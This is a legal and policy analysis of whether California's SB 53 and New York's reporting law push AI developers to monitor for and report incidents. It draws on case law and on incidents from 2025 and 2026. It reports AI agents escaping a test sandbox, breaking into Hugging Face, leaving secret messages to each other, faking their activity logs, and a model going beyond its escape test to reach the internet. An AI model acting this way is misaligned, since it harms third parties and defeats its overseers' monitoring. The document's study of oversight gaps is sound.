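Liability can even discourage a company from looking. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined the American rule that a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. A company that polices its staff deters some crimes, but it also uncovers evidence that prosecutors can use against it. If policing raises its expected liability overall, the company will police less, and a higher fine can reduce policing further.

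*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposed keeping companies liable but reducing the penalty for those that monitor, report and cooperate. The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the greater chance of being caught.

Monitoring customers creates evidence against a developer much as monitoring employees creates evidence against an employer, although a developer is not automatically liable for its customers' crimes. In the invented toxin case, lawyers for the injured would show the jury the unopened February alert. If a developer cannot properly staff its monitoring, its lawyers might therefore prefer that it have no classifier at all. Courts could remove this incentive by treating the lack of a classifier as carelessness too.

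### Other reasons to look

Companies also monitor to protect their own business. Criminals who use stolen cards or resell access cost a developer money, and competitors who train their own models on its model's answers threaten its lead. The same tools can detect these problems and dangerous misuse, so a developer that already runs them for commercial reasons pays little extra to look for weapons requests. If monitoring saves $1.5 million a year, as in the table above, the developer with a *B* of $20 million will monitor after all. It gains only about $0.1 million a year, though, and a rise in the cost of human reviewers could eliminate that gain.

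Commercial interests also affect what a company monitors. Competitors trying to copy a model tend to send very large numbers of requests, so a developer might set its systems to detect heavy use. But someone planning a poisoning might ask only forty questions over two months. A company's monitoring could therefore work well commercially and still be poorly suited to detecting the events in SB 53.

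A company has a reputational reason to look if it expects the public to blame it for missing something. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, which would be embarrassing for a company that sells security tools. Some companies publish threat reports about misuse they have caught, presumably because they expect credit for it. But such a report may make a company look as if it has a problem that competitors who publish nothing don't have.

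Discovery by outsiders can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to monitor. If the police, victims and journalists would bring half of all events to the developer's attention anyway, its own monitoring adds less, and *B* must be $77 million before monitoring is worth its cost. Outside discovery strengthens the incentive only if the developer loses money, through damages or lost customers, because it was the last to know.

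Employees make concealment riskier. If one employee in a team of ten is willing to go to the Attorney General, the chance of a hidden incident coming out may rise from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, which in the example is enough to make the developer report. But employees can only disclose what somebody at the company has seen, so they help least when the company never looked.

A company might respond by letting fewer people see the alerts. That would reduce the risk of a leak but make its monitoring worse, since each reviewer would have less time for each case.

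### Do companies look harder when the law rewards them?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies for looking for their own violations since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic search, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. A company that meets all the other conditions but did not find the violation through a systematic search gets a 75 per cent reduction in that part, so the remaining 25 per cent is a reward for searching. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

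In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) compared facilities that used the policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which people confess when they think they are likely to get caught and the penalty for confessing is low. It also suggests that reducing penalties for disclosure does little without inspectors.

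In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that had disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. The policy may not explain all of the improvement. Managers who volunteer a violation may have already decided to clean up, and a comparison with other companies can't fully separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the policy.

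Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found less encouraging evidence in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. They compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found by other means, and concluded that the disclosed ones were typically minor, often failures to file or keep records. Companies might be hiding their serious violations, or searching where they expect to find only small ones. The EPA might also be more likely to learn of serious violations before companies can disclose them. The data don't show which explanation is right, but either of the first two would be a problem for a law that relies on companies to report catastrophes.

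These studies apply only partly to AI. The EPA regulates many thousands of facilities, and violations are common enough to count. SB 53 covers a handful of companies, and the events it covers may not happen in most years, so nobody will be able to run the same comparisons. Environmental permits also define violations fairly precisely, whereas a developer has to judge whether supervision was "meaningful" or a risk "materially increased". None of the studies could count violations that neither the company nor the regulator found, so they are better evidence about disclosure than about how hard companies search.

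The finding about enforcement probably carries over best, because it does not depend on the type of violation. A company that expects an inspector has a reason to find its problems first. OES does not inspect developers, and neither state law gives a developer any credit for how it found an incident. A developer that catches an attack through its own monitoring and reports it on time is in the same position under SB 53 as one that first heard of it from the police.

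## What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed two weaknesses in the state laws. Some events fell outside the definition of a reportable incident, so the developer did not have to report them to the state even when it knew exactly what had happened. In other cases the developer learned of the event weeks or months late, which a wider definition would not have prevented. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both weaknesses.

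### Misuse that developers caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, warned the organisations under attack and informed the authorities. In November it announced that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little for them to check this.

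No state law required Anthropic to tell anyone about the campaign. SB 53 took effect only on 1 January 2026, and the campaign would not have qualified under it anyway, because there was no sign of deaths or of damage approaching $1 billion. Even if the damage had been that large, the few decisions humans made might have counted as "meaningful" oversight and kept the campaign outside the law.

Other companies also search for misuse and publish some of what they find. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than forty networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than twenty countries had tried to use Gemini, mostly for routine work such as research and fixing code. These publications and Anthropic's report on the first eight months of 2026 are good evidence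 that some developers look for misuse even though no American law requires it.

The threat reports are weaker evidence about what happens once a law attaches consequences to finding something. Almost nothing in them would have been reportable under SB 53, so the companies could search without creating a duty to report. The reports are also slow to appear. Anthropic published its account about two months after it detected the espionage campaign, far later than either state's deadline for a reportable incident. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so a government that relied on these reports would learn only of the cases they were willing to describe.

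### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Press reports soon revealed, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its abuse detection had flagged the account over violent content. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

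The reports were therefore accurate on the main point, that OpenAI knew about the user and did not tell the police. The company had this knowledge about eight months before the attack, so the case shows that a developer can monitor its users, learn this much, and still have no duty to report it. SB 53 would not have created that duty even if it had applied in Canada. In June 2025 nobody had been hurt, and the law does not cover threats. After the shooting, the number of deaths was far below 50, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include a shooting by a person among the kinds of model conduct it lists.

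Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI replied that it had changed its criteria for referring users to the police and that, under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

A developer with no monitoring would have had no banned account to explain. As with the unopened alert in the invented toxin example, OpenAI's own records became the evidence against it. But its critics blamed it for keeping quiet, not for monitoring, and a company can avoid that criticism by going to the police more readily. However, many people write about violence without ever intending it, and each referral gives the police someone's private conversations. A lawyer who wanted to avoid complaints about both silence and privacy might advise a company to flag fewer conversations.

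### The attack on Hugging Face

The summer's best-known containment incident began as a test of hacking ability. To see how far its models could go, OpenAI had disabled the safeguards it uses in commercial products. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the models also ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. Hundreds of AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They had apparently reasoned that the company might hold the answers to their test.

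OpenAI knew some of this long before the break-in. Metz and Stone's account of what happened in May comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates of the intrusion and the public disclosure, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison) covers the days in between.

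| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models under test reach the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems and copy private code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems and links it to its hacking tests |
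| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, hears that it has already done so, and realises that the two incidents are one |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public |

Accounts of who discovered the attack differ. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* credits Hugging Face with detecting the intrusion and shutting it down days before OpenAI made the connection. The California Department of Justice writes in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. But one heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reads "OpenAI detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". The day-by-day account largely reconciles the two versions. OpenAI found the trouble inside its own network on its own on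 19 July, but it learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack only through its exchange with Hugging Face the next day.

By 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion began, OpenAI's team had noticed that models were reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Washenko's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the staff who dealt with an outage in July did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

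Insufficient monitoring was only part of OpenAI's failure. Somebody noticed the problem in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. More monitoring would have helped only if OpenAI had also made someone responsible for acting on the results. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important.

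Cost and haste are likelier explanations for this than the incentive problem from the previous section, in which a developer avoids looking so that it has nothing to report. SB 53 usually does not require developers to report an escape that injures nobody, so the reporting duty gave OpenAI little reason to avoid finding one. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which OpenAI disputes. The commercial reasons for monitoring customers, such as fraud and copying by competitors, also do not apply to a company's own tests.

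Most of what the public knows about the spring comes from OpenAI. The company gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access only to records from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders have therefore not checked who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, the most important evidence on whether the company learned of the problem late or knew and responded late.

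### Did California's law require a report?

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of homeland security at OES, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. He was right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole a model's weights, and the harm was not catastrophic. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

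The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and only to tests designed to elicit that deception. Press accounts were therefore wrong to give the exclusion as a further reason. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

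The fourth kind of incident also does not require anyone to be hurt, and here the answer is less clear than Snow suggested. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that this was deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI would have had several replies:

- The agents may have faked the logs to pass the test, not to escape monitoring.
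- OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the models to hack, so the test could be said to have elicited the subversion of controls. The state would answer that a test of hacking is not a test of whether a model deceives its developer.
- The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Hugging Face suffered nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The state would answer that the risk is what counts. One of the listed kinds of conduct is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is what the agents carried out, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

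The last point would probably have decided the matter, and OpenAI was the first to judge it. OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it owed no report, but it was at least as reasonable to conclude that it did, since the company had just watched its agents attack a third party's systems for two days.

Snow may not have had the evidence for this argument, because METR published its findings on 26 August, sixteen days after the hearing. If the faked logs made the incident reportable and OpenAI learned of them only from METR's report, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been 10 September. OES cannot require a developer to hand over its logs, so it depended on the developer's account or on what outsiders published.

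The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which had wider categories of deception and loss of control, would probably have covered the attack. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it too. New York's law has the same four categories as the enacted SB 53, so it will not cover such attacks any better.

A spokesperson for OES defended the narrow scope of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the law, but the result is odd because, as KQED pointed out, California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it but has no similar duty for a company whose AI carries out the break-in. Hugging Face told the public what had happened to it five days before OpenAI did.

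OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, and according to KQED a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. Californian officials were not entitled to such a report, even though the company is based in their state.

### What developers found when they looked back

After the attack, OpenAI began searching its old records for other incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reported that by the end of September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The company was analysing almost 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, using about 7,000 graphics processors at more than $500,000 a day. It expected the work to take months because it had to reconstruct the agents' activity month by month.

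At that rate, three months of searching would cost over $45 million. Monitoring the agents as they ran would also have cost money, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to stop them. The search also depended on data that OpenAI happened to keep. If it had deleted its logs after each test, it would have had far less to search and fewer organisations to notify. Neither state law would have penalised it for deleting them unless its framework had included a promise to keep them.

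The review found incidents that nobody outside the company had reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Outsiders found other cases first, including the hijacking of a German website in May, which a Reuters report cited by Mission Local tied to OpenAI and which the company had not disclosed.

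In another case, which involved a Medicare portal, agents gained access in June, the company knew by August, and the government heard of it on 10 September. The first delay lasted at least a month, and no reporting deadline could have started during it because the company did not know of the access. The second delay was between the company learning of the access and telling the government. If the access had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired no later than 3 September, and California's 15-day deadline no later than 15 September. A deadline as short as New York's would therefore have shortened the second delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first.

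Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into places where they should not have been, KPBS reported. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The test runs involved dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The timing suggests that OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. If so, Anthropic had the evidence for up to three months without knowing what it meant.

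Anthropic found incidents sooner when it was testing for them. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went beyond the request by finding a way to reach the wider internet. Anthropic knew about this quickly because the test was designed to see whether it would happen. The incidents it found late occurred in tests meant to measure something else.

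The reviews began after one victim noticed an intrusion and made it public, not because of a legal duty. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had avoided them. Meta has since disclosed some. If a company has not looked back through its records, its statement that it knows of no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

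### Which cases show which failure

The two weaknesses call for different remedies, and most of the cases show mainly one of them.

| Case | When the developer knew | Would a wider definition have produced a report? | Would better monitoring have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | During the campaign, in September 2025 | Yes, if it covered supervised attacks and attacks that cause less than catastrophic harm | Little, since Anthropic found it |
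| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025, about eight months before the shooting | Only if it covered threats by users | Little, since OpenAI had already flagged the account |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Warning signs in May 2026, the attack itself on 20 July | Yes, but only after the attack | Yes, if staff had acted on the result |
| Medicare portal | August 2026, after access in June | Yes, but not before August | Yes |
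| Anthropic's test incidents | Around July 2026, after events from April onwards | Yes, but months late | Yes |

A wider definition of a reportable incident would have made the least difference to public knowledge of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced it voluntarily two weeks before California's deadline, which would have been 4 August. The definition matters more for events that developers did not announce. Even then, a company would have had to find an event before reporting it to the state, and several were found only because of a search that no law required.

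In the misuse cases, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI found both customers through their own monitoring. They would have learned nothing new from a duty to monitor, though it might have made a less careful company do the same. This difference does not prove that developers monitor customers well, because the list cannot include misuse they missed. Hugging Face had security staff who could recognize the signs of an automated attack, but few victims of fraud or poisoning would have such staff.

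### The state's investigation

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained information that had not come through the reporting system. When he subpoenaed OpenAI, the California Department of Justice also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

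The state alleges in its complaint of 16 November that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reported that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. It is unclear, at least from the complaint's opening account, how many of these incidents affected anyone outside OpenAI, and "lost control" may not mean the same thing there as in SB 53. Even so, the state learned the total by legally compelling OpenAI to provide it, after a public scandal had given the state a reason to ask.

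California alleges that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the Hugging Face attack to understand and address such behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

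The lawsuit may affect how willing other developers are to search their old test records for incidents. According to KPBS, the state drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had begun to publish voluntarily. A competitor could conclude that such a search will mainly produce material for a complaint. It could also conclude that hiding the results is dangerous, since the state has shown that it will issue subpoenas and complain about incomplete answers. Which conclusion a company draws probably depends on whether it thinks an outsider will catch it, as Hugging Face caught OpenAI.

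Other investigators are asking similar questions. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA as *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, that Iowa's Attorney General was leading a coalition of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. None of these investigations depends on a developer having filed an incident report.

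Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and OES's first public summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." In their Carnegie study on implementing the act, Ziosi and colleagues list getting the government enough information on serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. If OES has received no reports, that would be consistent with full compliance, because none of the publicly known incidents clearly met the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

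## Can a developer that avoided knowing be treated as if it knew?

A developer that avoided knowing about an incident can sometimes be treated as if it knew, if it had some warning of that particular incident. Courts have long refused to let people escape a knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the last piece of proof. In some settings, California law goes further and treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Both approaches require that someone at the company already had some facts, so a developer that never built any monitoring and heard nothing from outsiders is the hardest to hold responsible.

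No court appears to have applied these ideas to SB 53, and New York's reporting rule does not take effect until January 2027. The cases below come from other fields, including drug smuggling, patents and banking, so they suggest how a judge might reason about an AI developer but do not settle the question.

### Avoiding the last piece of proof

The best-known American case on wilful blindness is *United States v. Jewell*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided in 1976. Jewell drove a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he had seen the compartment but did not know what was in it. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if his ignorance came from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth", and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

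Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He thought the judge should have told the jury that it could convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs and did not actually believe that it contained none. Those conditions come from section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under that section, a person who meets both conditions counts as knowing the fact, even if he did nothing to avoid finding out.

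The Supreme Court added that further condition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company called Pentalpha had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents but did not tell him it was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must:

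1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both parts of the test. Its president knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack American markings, and the Court could see no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Kennedy dissented again, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute to cover it.

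*Global-Tech* was a civil case, so California's Attorney General could cite it in a suit for civil penalties, although a state court need not follow it when interpreting a state statute. The Court wrote that its test "surpasses recklessness and negligence", so it is not enough that a company ran a known risk or should have known about one.

For a catastrophe, the first part of the test is the harder one to meet. The hypothetical developer that weighed the cost of monitoring faced a 10 per cent chance of a reportable event each year. If it doesn't monitor, it believes that no such event has probably occurred, and it is right nine years out of ten. Courts have not fixed a percentage for "high probability", but 10 per cent is surely too low. Reportable incidents are rare by definition, so a developer can nearly always claim that it thought none had occurred.

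The developer's belief could change suddenly, however. Suppose the police announce that poisoners got their recipe from an AI model, and only two companies sell a model that could have provided it. Each company then has reason to think there is about a 50% chance that its model was involved. If one of them tells its staff not to search the logs, it has gone a long way towards meeting both parts of the test.

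The second part is also difficult to apply, because the Court wrote of deliberate "actions". Cancelling a classifier is clearly an action, but never buying one may not be. The developer's lawyers would stress the word "actions", and the state would answer that Pentalpha's most damaging act was partly an omission, since it failed to mention something to its lawyer.

### Knowing that misuse happens in general

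Every large developer knows that some people misuse its models, and several publish reports on the misuse. In two cases about online platforms, the federal appeals court in New York refused to treat this kind of general awareness as knowledge of particular wrongs.

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller argued that eBay was responsible for sellers of fake Tiffany silver. About three quarters of the items Tiffany bought in tests were counterfeit. The trial judge found flaws in the test method, but eBay knew generally that sellers were listing counterfeits. The appeals court held that, to be liable, eBay had to know or have reason to know about particular listings, and eBay had removed the ones Tiffany reported. The court warned that a company with reason to suspect its users may not shield itself from learning of particular sales by "looking the other way". It found that eBay, which was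 spending up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, had not done so.

In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), owners of films and television programmes sued YouTube over clips that users had uploaded. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. The federal statute that protects such websites does not require them to monitor their users, but a company loses protection if it knows of infringing material and leaves it up. The appeals court read this to mean knowledge of specific material. It accepted that wilful blindness to specific infringements could count as knowledge, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether YouTube had been wilfully blind. In 2013 he found no evidence that it had.

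If three quarters was not enough, a developer that knows a tiny fraction of its customers ask about poisons will not count as knowing about a poisoning. A reporting law gives courts another reason to require knowledge of a specific event. A developer must tell OES the date of the incident, why it qualifies and what happened, and it cannot do this for an incident it merely assumes took place.

A company can still be treated as if it knew when it designs its product to avoid knowing. In the *Aimster* case of 2003, the federal appeals court in Chicago considered a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' exchanges and then claimed not to know what they were copying. Judge Richard Posner held that the service could not gain immunity by using encryption to avoid knowledge. But the only examples of files to share in Aimster's tutorial were copyrighted music, so it was easy to infer what most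 users were doing. Nobody could infer mass poisoning in the same way from the ordinary use of a general-purpose model.

### When a suspicion is enough

California's doctrine of constructive notice requires less fault than wilful blindness, because failing to inquire out of carelessness or laziness is enough. Under section 19 of the state's Civil Code, a person who has actual notice of circumstances that would lead a prudent person to inquire about a particular fact has constructive notice of the fact itself, if the inquiry might have revealed it.

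The section has two limits. The person must actually know the circumstances that call for an inquiry, so the section does not require anyone to investigate without a reason. An inquiry must also have been capable of revealing the answer, which matters when a company has deleted its records.

California courts interpret "discovery" in a similar way. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman sued drug companies over injuries from DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She had one year to sue after discovering her claim. She had suspected wrongdoing by 1978 but did not sue until 1981, and she argued that she had been waiting until she had a realistic case against someone. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late because a claimant who suspects wrongdoing must go and find the facts and "cannot wait for the facts to find her".

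The US Supreme Court reached a related result in *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), which concerned a time limit in a securities law that ran from "the discovery of the facts". The Court held that these included facts a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered, although the statute does not mention diligence. But the time limit did not start merely because an investor had reason to begin investigating.

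A developer might be in much the same position as Jolly if it has heard something worrying and the state argues that its time to report began then. However, Jolly already knew she was injured, which gave her an obvious reason to investigate. She also lost only the right to sue, whereas a developer that "should have discovered" an incident would face a penalty, and courts may want clearer statutory language before they impose one.

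### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know things only through people. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as having notice of whatever its agents have notice of and should, with ordinary care, communicate to it. New York courts also generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. They make an exception for an employee who has entirely abandoned the company's interests, for example by stealing from it, but not for one who was merely lazy or afraid of a manager.

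Whether a company knows what its employee knows depends partly on the employee's job. If a safety analyst reads an attacker's conversations and recognises the plot, the company knows about it too, because passing this on is part of her job. The link between the employee's knowledge and the company's is weaker if a salesperson hears over dinner that a client has been asking odd questions about toxins.

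A harder problem arises when no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several smaller cheques to a single teller at once. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank reported none of these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction and upheld the bank's conviction.

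Other judges have resisted the idea of collective knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it for claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes those who knowingly defraud the government. The court thought it would make companies liable for a loose form of constructive knowledge that the statute did not allow. That dispute was about whether a company can be guilty when none of its employees is. SB 53 does not make guilt a condition of its penalty for failing to report, so the state would only need to combine the facts that different employees knew, which is a more modest claim.

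The question would matter at a company like OpenAI, where the staff who dealt with the July outage did not know the significance of the escapes their colleagues had seen in May. If the attack on Hugging Face had been reportable, the state could have argued that OpenAI knew in July everything the two groups knew between them. OpenAI could have replied that even the combined facts showed only that something had got out and something was wrong, not that Hugging Face had been attacked.

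### The word "discovering" in California

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. A court could read "discovering" to require confirmation, to require actual knowledge, or to include what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The last reading would amount to a duty to inquire, at least for developers that have had a warning.

The best argument for that reading rests on the act's purpose and on how lawyers use the word "discovery". The California Legislature found that timely reporting is "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of risks, and section 5(b) requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. California lawyers have long used "discovery" to include what a person should have found out, and judges usually assume that legislators know how courts use a word. The legislature also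 did not use the phrase "actual knowledge", which the US Supreme Court took literally in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020). The state could add that the main sentence requires a developer to report "any" critical safety incident, and that discovery only determines when the report is due. If discovery means actual knowledge, a developer can postpone the report indefinitely by not reading its own alerts.

The developer's best argument comes from the two other uses of "discovers" in the same section, because courts normally give a word the same meaning throughout a section. A developer that "discovers information" about an incident after filing its report may file an amended one. This can only mean information it has actually learned, because nobody can amend a report with facts they do not have. A developer that "discovers" an imminent danger to life must alert the authorities within 24 hours. If that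 included dangers it merely should have noticed, a company could break the law within a day of an event nobody there had heard of.

Other parts of the statute also point in the developer's favour. The whistleblower chapter protects employees with "reasonable cause to believe" that something is wrong, so the legislature had a phrase for less than actual knowledge but used a different one for incident reports. It also addressed detection separately, by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. A general duty to inquire under the reporting section would overlap with that requirement and would extend to smaller frontier developers, which the legislature excused from having a framework.

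The liberal construction clause helps the state but does not settle the question. The developer would object that courts read penalties narrowly, but California's Supreme Court said in 1996, in a case about lead in taps, that this principle generally applies to criminal statutes and not to those with only civil penalties. Even so, a liberal reading must fit the statute's words, and according to the findings, the act aims at transparency and leaves "due care" to developers.

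The developer's argument against a general duty to look is probably the stronger one. A court could still cover the worst conduct without creating such a duty. It could hold that "discovering" normally requires somebody at the company to know, that a person who deliberately avoids confirming an incident counts as knowing, and that a company may not hold back strong evidence while it waits for certainty. This would respect the act's purpose without giving "discovering" a meaning that does not fit the amended reports. It is much less certain that a court would apply section 19 to a company that was merely careless.

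### "Reasonable belief" in New York

New York's wording is easier to analyse. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period can start when a company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", whatever it concludes from them.

Suppose an analyst knows that sixty people in one city have been poisoned with a rare toxin, and that a customer there spent February asking the model how to make and spread it. She tells herself that the customer is probably a student writing a thesis. The 72-hour reporting period starts anyway, but in California the company could argue that it had not discovered anything until she changed her mind.

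The rule therefore applies to a developer that refuses to draw conclusions, but not to one that refuses to gather facts. To apply it to a developer that refuses to gather facts, a court would have to treat deliberately avoiding facts as "learning" them. *Global-Tech* offers some support for that reading. The state would have slightly less to prove than in California, because it would need to show only that the developer avoided facts that would have supported a reasonable belief.

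A court would have little reason to weaken a trigger that legislators had insisted on. The New York State Senate's bill also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A company can therefore report based on a reasonable belief without conceding fault, which undercuts any complaint that the rule forces it to confess too early.

New York's act contains no instruction to construe it liberally, and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger uses "discovers", as California's does. The same section elsewhere refers to learning facts that support a reasonable belief, which suggests that New York's legislators thought "discovers" was narrower. A developer in California could cite this to argue for a narrow reading of "discovers" there, although a later law in another state is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant.

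### What has anyone said about it?

Lawyers and researchers have discussed related issues but have not answered this question. The law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* page advises that developers "must create mechanisms to monitor for and report critical safety incidents" under SB 53. The act does not state this requirement in those words. The firm may have been referring to the framework, or may have meant that, in practice, a company cannot report incidents on time if it has no way of noticing them.

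Davis Wright Tremaine is more careful, listing detection systems among the steps companies should take to prepare for New York's law, alongside internal procedures for telling a technical bug from a critical safety incident. These systems would watch for access to model weights, loss of control and models trying to get around their safeguards. It does not mention monitoring for customer misuse.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. It concludes that the reporting laws leave important gaps in how incidents come to light. This argument for changing the laws does not depend on whether a company that avoided finding an incident has already broken them.

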